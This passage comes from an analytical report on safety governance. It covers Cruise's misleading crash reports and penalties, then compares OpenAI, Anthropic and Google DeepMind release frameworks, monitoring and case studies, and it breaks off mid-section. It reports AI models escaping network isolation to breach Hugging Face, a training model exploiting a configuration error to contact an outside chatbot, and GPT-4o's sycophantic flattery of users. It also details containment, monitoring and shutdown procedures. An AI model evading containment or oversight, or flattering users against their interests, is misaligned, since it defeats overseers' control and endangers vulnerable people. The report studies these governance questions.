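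In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

Cruise's admission of intent is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's explanation for the omissions in the written reports, which the firm attributed to weak supervision and lawyers who misunderstood the rules. The admission does not directly contradict the firm's finding on intent, because that finding, according to Cruise's summary, covers the oral briefings of October 3, while the charge concerned the written report. Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission is not equivalent to a court's finding, but it deserves considerable weight because it was against Cruise's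 interest.

### Penalties and the end of the robotaxi business

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC, June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting | Two incomplete crash reports |
| Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | A false report |

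In December 2023, the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face penalties for incomplete information and misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000. At a hearing in February, the judge asked why it should pay less than the maximum, and Cruise's president raised the offer during the hearing, Local News Matters reported. The final amount was $7,500 for each day Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). SFist (2024) reported that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise had paid the injured woman $8 million.

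Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise had to report its safety measures every 90 days, including any results that would require it to cut back operations. This was close to requiring the company to share its stop rules with a regulator. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, but the wider consequences were far more serious. Cruise stopped driverless service in every city and recalled the software on 950 cars. Vogt and other senior executives left, and the company cut 24 percent of its staff.

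On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and did not mention the crash. According to Mathews (2024), GM executives had said for more than a year that the cars would return.

Losing that year probably weakened the business, but GM's stated reasons are also plausible. GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. It expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year, so the three penalties combined were less than one day's savings.

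### How fear for reputation affects decisions

Fear for its reputation gives a company a reason to be cautious before a release, because waiting can avoid bad publicity. Once a failure has caused harm, the company can influence only what people learn about it, so the same fear becomes a reason to stay silent, especially when disclosure is optional and the company holds the evidence. Boeing's managers between the two MAX crashes and Guidant's managers before the *Times* article were in a similar position.

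A company benefits financially from hiding information only if the truth is likely to stay hidden. Suppose full disclosure would cost it $10 million in lost business, while being caught hiding information would cost $50 million. Withholding has the lower expected cost only if the chance of exposure is below 20 percent.

Cruise was almost certain to be exposed. Scores of employees knew the information it withheld, and NHTSA and the city had both seen or received the full video by the end of the day after the crash. After the suspension, one engineer wrote that it had been predictable the DMV would learn all the details. Withholding the information was therefore a poor decision even for a company that cared only about its image. Executives seem to have focused on immediate press coverage and neglected how the company would look a month later.

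Cruise's openness on October 3 varied with its obligations and its control over the evidence. It was least open with reporters, because it had no duty to inform them and they depended on it for the video. It sent NHTSA the full video after the agency requested it, and it answered the city officials once they had seen the car move. The written report to NHTSA was an exception, since Cruise left out the dragging even though disclosure was mandatory. Mandatory reporting is of limited use if the person writing the report doesn't know the facts and the people who do know them don't correct the report.

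The same fear later led Cruise to stop driving. On October 3, its leaders kept the fleet running despite the engineers' concerns. On October 27, after the suspension had made the dragging national news, Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless service in all its markets to earn public trust, and that the pause was "not related to any new on-road incidents". The software was equally dangerous on both dates, but by the end of the month continuing to drive threatened Cruise's reputation more than stopping did.

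### What safety failures cost in market value

Economists measure the cost of bad news to shareholders with event studies. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then compare the actual return on the day of the news with the return they would have expected:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βR*ₘ)

Here *R* is the return on the company's shares, *R*ₘ is the market's return, and *α* and *β* describe the usual relationship between them. If shares in a $20 billion company fall 4 percent on a day when this relationship predicts a 1 percent fall, the abnormal return is −3 percent, and the news has cost shareholders about $600 million.

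Studies disagree about how much recalls cost shareholders. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that shareholders lost far more from drug and car recalls than the recalls' direct expense, which would suggest a heavy penalty to reputation. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined the car recalls and found little evidence of any loss.

The evidence on airline crashes is more consistent. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that serious accidents reduced the value of an airline's shares, but by much less than the accidents cost society. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that shares lost value when the airline was at fault but did not react significantly when it was not.

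If investors mainly punish fault, a company has a strong reason to fight over who caused an accident, as Cruise did when it publicized the Nissan's role. Cruise was right that the Nissan hit the pedestrian first. But Cruise's own software was responsible for the dragging, so the company had most reason to play that down.

These studies can't measure how much a company might save by hiding a failure, because they cover only failures that became public. Averages for established companies are also a poor guide to a young one with a single product that depends on a few permits. Cruise's loss in value can't be measured cleanly because its shares were not publicly traded. If a subsidiary worth $5 billion lost a fifth of its value, a parent worth $50 billion would fall by only about 2 percent, and other news about the parent could easily mask that drop.

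Share prices also reflect both damage to a company's reputation and the fines and lawsuits that investors expect, which can be large. In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million after admitting that it had failed to tell NHTSA about a defective switch, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That was 1,800 times Cruise's criminal fine. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths from the defect.

### Documented and inferred motives

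The evidence of motive is much better for some of Cruise's decisions than for others.

| Decision | Documented reason | Possible motive that remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the public statement unchanged | Fear of losing credibility and prompting more coverage | None needed |
| Say nothing about the dragging to NHTSA and the DMV | Belief that the video was enough | Hope that officials would not notice |
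| Omit it from the written report | Narrow reading of the rules; later, an admitted intent to influence the investigation | Fear of publicity as the reason for that intent |
| Keep the fleet running | Too little data to justify grounding it | Fear of headlines, or a wish to protect the planned expansion |
| End the robotaxi business | Cost and competition | Lasting damage from the crash |

Some evidence suggests that Cruise also feared for its reputation when it dealt with regulators. In notes for a call with NHTSA on October 13, staff complained that federal investigations were "reputationally harmful, particularly in a nascent industry". The DMV's director had also been due at Cruise's offices on October 3 to discuss expanding the San Francisco fleet. Cruise therefore had a reason that morning to play down the dragging, but this doesn't prove that anyone acted on it.

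Prosecutors can prove that a company misled a regulator without proving why. In its case against Toyota, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the company had claimed to have addressed the root cause of unintended acceleration while knowing that it had not recalled some cars with similar design features. That allegation concerns what Toyota knew and said, and does not depend on whether the company feared bad publicity, the cost of a larger recall or both.

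The motive for keeping Cruise's fleet running is the hardest to establish. Vogt and West gave a reason based on safety data, and they may have believed it. Executives who had spent the morning defending the car's conduct would also have found it awkward to ground the fleet that afternoon, but none of the messages Quinn Emanuel quoted shows this influenced them.

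## Who approves a frontier AI model, and under which rules

US developers of frontier AI models largely write their own release rules, whereas Cruise needed permits from two state agencies. Twelve companies had published such rules by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

Before deciding whether to launch a model publicly, the developer has to decide whether to continue training it and whether to let its own staff use it. These earlier decisions matter because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access. In July 2026 OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表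 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A review held only before public launches would not have covered it.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies rate what a model can do, whereas aircraft engineers rate failures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability thresholds in each of three areas. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat.

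| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits important software flaws | Does the same with unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
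| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A High rating in biology or cybersecurity requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model to the public. It must also protect the model from theft during development. In cybersecurity, the company needs further safeguards before large-scale internal use, in case the model itself misbehaves. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release the model.

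Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have used thresholds similar to OpenAI's but worded differently. In biology, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background obtain and use biological weapons. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm people with low to medium resources could be expected to cause. The same test results could therefore put a model above one company's threshold and below another's.

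OpenAI's fixed date keeps the baseline from rising with each release. If the company instead compared each model with the best tools currently on sale, small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any model crossing the threshold.

None of these thresholds includes a maximum probability of harm. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the company gives no figure for what is sufficient. Suppose people make 10,000 serious attempts to get help with a weapon, and the safeguards stop 99 percent of them. The other 100 attempts get an answer. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the people who got those answers could build a weapon, which nobody can estimate well. An aviation-style limit might therefore give a false impression of precision. But without a number, outsiders can't tell whether the company accepts more risk from one model than it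 did from the last.

### From test results to OpenAI's chief executive

Before releasing a model, OpenAI's staff are supposed to run automated tests for each of the three areas. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals. For each test, the company chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. For example, if that score is 70 percent on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work, a model that gets 74 percent may have crossed the threshold.

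The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has reached the High threshold, or ask for a slower investigation, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The score does not automatically determine its decision. The group treats any test result as a lower limit on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

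A model that the group rates High also needs a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could contribute to severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the residual risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. It might, for example, recommend limiting access to the model's full biological abilities to laboratories whose identity OpenAI has checked.

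The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. That person can reject the group's recommendation or decide without it. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a release by withholding its advice.

The chief executive or the designated person also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. This arrangement makes it clear who is responsible for a release and prevents a divided committee from delaying a harmless product indefinitely. But members who repeatedly advise against releases frustrate the person who decides whether to reappoint them. As a partial check, any employee can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, although OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive details.

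The group also depends on the people who produce the evidence. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which four outside organizations assess the company's work from within.

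### The Safety and Security Committee

The chief executive answers to the board. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review release decisions and demand reports, and under the Preparedness Framework the board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

The committee can require additional safeguards and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own release thresholds. This power is on record with the Delaware attorney general, who reviewed OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. It gives the committee a clearer safety mandate than any Boeing board committee had before the MAX crashes.

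The committee may not be fully informed when a model is released. OpenAI promises it "visibility into processes" and lets it ask for more, but the framework does not require the committee to approve each release or to read the two reports beforehand. Directors can only ask for information if they know there is something to ask about, as Boeing's board found with MCAS. A rule that the committee automatically receives every report on a High or Critical model, along with any dissent within the advisory group, would reduce that problem.

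### OpenAI's three gates

The Preparedness Framework deals mainly with public release. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI added more detailed requirements for the two earlier gates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, so its involvement in the earlier reviews is apparently optional.

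**Continuing training.** OpenAI does not yet trust its training methods to make a model safe at this stage, so it relies on containment and monitoring. Three layers of isolation separate the model from the internet, and the company has its strongest models try to break through them. OpenAI now requires monitoring of tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use.

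The July break-in shows why this requirement can't depend entirely on an earlier judgment of the model's abilities. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Boeing's mild rating of MCAS had a similar effect.

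The monitoring includes something close to a stop rule. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI can then cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order.

Even when monitoring detects a problem quickly, people can take hours to stop the model. On September 20, 2026, a model in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, 日本時事新聞 reports. If the alarm was the most serious kind, OpenAI paused the work well after its own deadline. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models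 until October 1.

OpenAI has not finished its rules for deciding whether to continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. In September it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run, and that it was still working on a framework to codify this requirement (OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*).

**Internal deployment.** At this gate the model leaves its isolated environment. Employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's messages, source code and infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model respects security restrictions and whether monitors can detect misbehavior. One method is to replay records of employees' past programming tasks and see how the new model would have acted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that the alignment evaluation for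 GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was "blocking", meaning internal use could not begin until the process was complete. After this gate, OpenAI still monitors everything its frontier models do internally.

**Public release** sharply increases the number of users, some of whom will try to make the model cause harm. OpenAI runs more safety tests, attacks its own safeguards with automated tools and publishes the results in a document called a system card. For its most capable models, it also uses outside testers. OpenAI considers warnings from internal deployment when it decides whether to release the model, which makes internal deployment a kind of staged rollout, though an imperfect one because employees are unlikely to behave like criminals or spies.

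### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, gave an internal safety official more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group has. Staff reported on the model's abilities and, if necessary, on its safeguards. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided together. Before releasing the model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

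Anthropic created the Trust so that people without a financial stake in the company would eventually choose a majority of its directors. Under this policy, the Trust did not vote on releases and had only indirect influence, because executives answered to a board whose membership it could change. That may be enough to discourage a reckless policy over several years, but it would be a slow way to block a particular release.

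The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigns the release decision to a corporate governance body instead of a named executive. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover misuse, AI research and misalignment (models that might undermine human control). When a model reaches a threshold, the company must produce a safety case, and the governance body must find it adequate before general release. Google DeepMind extended this review to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced AI research abilities.

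| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing training | Isolation and monitoring; a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No promise to pause unilaterally since February 2026 | Conditions for halting development |
| Internal deployment | Alignment and monitoring tests before staff use the model | Review of extensive internal use, as California law requires | Safety case for large-scale use of models with advanced research abilities |
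| Public release | Safeguards that match the threshold; advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards that match the threshold (version 2.2) | Safety case for each threshold reached |
| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer (version 2.2) | Corporate governance body |
| Role of the board or equivalent | Board can reverse the decision; its safety committee can halt a release | Board and Trust informed before release (version 2.2) | Not assigned to a named board committee |

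Promises to stop are common but not universal. METR counted nine policies with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development. All three companies in the table had both kinds at the time, while Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting a release.

### Clauses that loosen the rules

The best-known escape clause, in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

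The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. If OpenAI blocks people who know about a rival model that will help them plan an attack, most will switch to it, while OpenAI's legitimate users will still have some requests wrongly refused. However, some attackers won't know about the rival model or will fail to get useful help from it, and the rival may later fix its safeguards. The clause also lets the least careful developer set the reference point for everyone else. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage, but the company itself judges whether they are met.

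When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. Two models with the same abilities and safeguards could therefore get different recommendations, depending on what was already on the market. This influence from competitors can be less visible, because the requirement to announce a reduction in safeguards does not clearly apply to this ordinary assessment.

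The rule for Critical models is also flexible. OpenAI promised to halt development until it had "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so it can end the halt by writing the standard. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused work that did not meet stricter security requirements and let other work continue (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By September 1, it had rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

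That sequence is defensible if the new requirements were adequate, and acting before the rating was certain was more cautious than waiting for proof. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and in mid-August it was still planning the revision. It therefore had to decide what a Critical model required while preparing to launch one, when strict requirements would have been most expensive.

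Anthropic went further by changing its central promise, which was to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what other developers do. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

This argument has some force because one company's pause does not remove the danger from its rivals' models. But Anthropic could have foreseen the problem in 2023, when it first published the policy and already had competitors. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and a company that withdraws the promise under competitive pressure gives outsiders a reason to trust its other voluntary commitments less. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a rule about when it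 must.

### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turns some of these promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines thresholds and assesses catastrophic risk. The law also calls for the company to review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. California does not set the thresholds. Because it is hard to penalize a company for breaking a vague promise, lawyers have a reason to keep the framework's wording loose.

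OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with the law. According to OpenAI (2026), its separate Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

The legal document is stricter in one respect, because it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. It also commits OpenAI not to release a model whose residual risk is unacceptable. But it does not require OpenAI to halt development at its highest cybersecurity level, which closely matches the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold. That promise appears only in the voluntary framework. The legal document covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

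Signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that they don't run out of thresholds as their models improve. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance in Europe and its board oversees these risks there, so both that board and the parent company's safety committee have a role.

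Under its legal framework, OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. These conditions could serve as stop rules, but if one occurs in Europe, the stated consequence is a new risk assessment and an updated report, not automatic withdrawal. OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though customers may keep using the old one.

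Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026, and it led to the December pledges to hire outside auditors. Reuters listed the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They also agreed to set up internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

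## How AI release decisions have gone in practice

AI companies publish their release rules but rarely describe the meetings where they apply them. No accident investigator has examined the release of a frontier model, and no court has ruled on whether such a release was careless. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from company announcements, employees who talked to reporters, and testimony in a lawsuit about another subject.

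### GPT-4 in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel of the two companies that was supposed to review new models first.

The basic fact is well established because Microsoft admitted it after first denying it. The Office of Senator Warren (2024) described the reversal in an August 2024 letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* dates the admission to April 2026, after *The New Yorker* investigated the episode, but the letter shows it came at least 20 months earlier.

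It is less clear who was responsible. According to *The New Yorker*'s account, which Madhyamam summarizes, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If that is right, Microsoft made the release decision, and the joint board could not stop a partner that already had the model. The same account says OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test at the time, so the advice against it must have come from less senior staff if both claims are true. Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. It is uncertain whether Altman knew about it by then.

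Microsoft was preparing a new version of Bing to compete with Google, so competition is a plausible reason it didn't wait for the review, but none of these accounts shows its actual motive.

OpenAI's directors had trouble getting reliable information about other releases too. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Toner also said that OpenAI announced ChatGPT that year without warning the board (Meyer, 2024, *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud*). OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, which may be why nobody thought the directors needed to know about it. Like Boeing's directors,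 they depended on the chief executive to tell them what was important.

### The testimony in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. At the trial in spring 2026, the jury heard testimony about another model that may not have gone through the Deployment Safety Board's review.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, 2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, whose account did not match Altman's (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026).

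Murati's account of what the two men told her is good evidence, because she heard both of them herself and testified under oath. Her belief that Altman lied is an inference, since she would have heard the same conflicting stories if he had misunderstood the lawyers. Murati now runs a competing company, but she wanted Altman to stay when the board fired him in November 2023, and she pressed the directors to justify their decision, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

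McCauley gave a similar account in a recorded deposition and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider article. The article places the launch in India, which suggests that two episodes were mixed up. The India test in 2022 used an early GPT-4, and OpenAI didn't introduce GPT-4 Turbo until November 2023.

It is also uncertain whether OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asserted that it did when he questioned David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit organizations. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. But Schizer was giving an opinion on facts Molo had asked him to assume, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour.

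GPT-4 Turbo was a cheaper, updated version of a model already on sale, so it was reasonable to ask whether it needed a full review. OpenAI had said that the Deployment Safety Board would approve models "above a certain capability threshold", and Senator Warren's office asked what that threshold was. A medical device maker would have had to explain in writing whether its updated product needed a full review. If Murati is right, OpenAI settled the question with a verbal assurance, which a phone call to the general counsel would have put in doubt.

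The third witness, Rosie Campbell, had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. She testified that the company had become more focused on products and had eliminated both of its long-term safety teams. This is evidence about the company's priorities, not about a particular release. Campbell also told the jury that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety, and that she had signed the 2023 letter asking for Altman's return because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart. She seems to have been a fairly balanced witness, since both statements hurt the side that had called her.

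Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication to the directors. Her testimony supports Toner's account, but she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

OpenAI has responded more to the general accusation than to the specific ones. Altman told the court that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). When Molo asked whether he was trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports. In 2024, after Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, OpenAI pointed to an independent review it had commissioned, which concluded that the board had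 not fired Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That finding about the directors' reasons does not establish whether they had received accurate information, or whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board.

The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict doesn't settle the disputes over the releases. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

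### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which became the standard model in ChatGPT. A senior employee resigned soon afterward, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and another former employee said the safety work was rushed to meet a shipping date. Senator Warren's office quoted both. Without the test results or a list of tests OpenAI planned but dropped, outsiders can't judge how much the hurry affected the release decision.

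Outsiders know far more about an update to GPT-4o a year later, because OpenAI published a candid post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company gave all ChatGPT users the new version. It was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which is dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

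The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery. User ratings can increase flattery because people often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them.

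The reviewers had conflicting evidence:

| Evidence before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on checks by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None among the tests used for release decisions |

OpenAI considered holding back the update solely because of the testers' subjective impressions, but decided to launch it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

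The user trial measured which version people preferred, when OpenAI needed to know whether flattery was bad for them. If 55 percent of users prefer the flattering version, testing it on a million people instead of a thousand would only make the company much surer of that preference. The experts' unease was the only evidence that came close to the actual fault. It was vague, and a company that blocked every release because somebody disliked the model's tone would release very little, but OpenAI could have spent a few days finding out what bothered the testers.

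OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It monitored the update over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Altman publicly acknowledged the problem that Sunday. By comparison, Waymo took 38 days after the first school bus violation to order an urgent fix. OpenAI had an older version ready, and the fault was easy to see because users were posting absurd examples online. OpenAI says it acted on user feedback and internal signals, but outsiders cannot separate their influence from that of the public ridicule.

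This is the clearest case of a company weighing its evidence by judgment and getting it wrong. Preset criteria would not have helped, because the reviewers had none for sycophancy. OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

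OpenAI wrote the post-mortem itself and did not name the people who made the decision. But it admitted overruling testers' concerns, which a company would not invent to make itself look better.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was more cautious in April 2026, when it announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but chose not to release it to the public. According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to about 50 organizations that build or defend important software, so that they could find and repair the flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

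Independent evidence suggests that the model was unusually capable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2026 that Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat its small, weakly defended test network.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to restrict the model, according to the model's system card. Executives judged that a general release would be too dangerous, although their own rules would have allowed it. In the GPT-4o case, judgment had instead favored release. But a company that restricts a model voluntarily can also lift the restriction when it likes. By June, Anthropic had two newer models on the market, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the US government then briefly forced it to disable.

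The decision was also good publicity. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises its abilities, and the few customers given access included some of the largest technology companies in the world. But Anthropic also gave up the revenue from a general release while OpenAI and Google were competing for the same customers. The company's stated reason is plausible and fits the evidence about the model, but only internal records could show how much publicity influenced the decision.

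### GPT-6 Astra

Five months later OpenAI did offer a highly capable hacking model to the public, with new safeguards. The decision took about four weeks from the first warning:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face break-in, pauses some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| August 6 | Concludes that it can't rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity |
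| August 28 | Restarts a large training run that it had held back until new security requirements were in place |
| September 1 | Rates Astra Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Releases Astra, first to a limited set of organizations |

The rating itself is convincing. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently published flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of a well-protected operating system.

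The Critical threshold requires such attacks against "many" well-protected systems. The examples OpenAI published cover only a few, so it could have argued for the lower, cheaper rating, but it chose the stricter one. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and that this supported OpenAI's rating. The institute had switched off the safeguards and mistakenly given the models some extra access, so the result is evidence about what Astra can do, not about whether the public version is safe.

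For that question, most of the published evidence is OpenAI's own:

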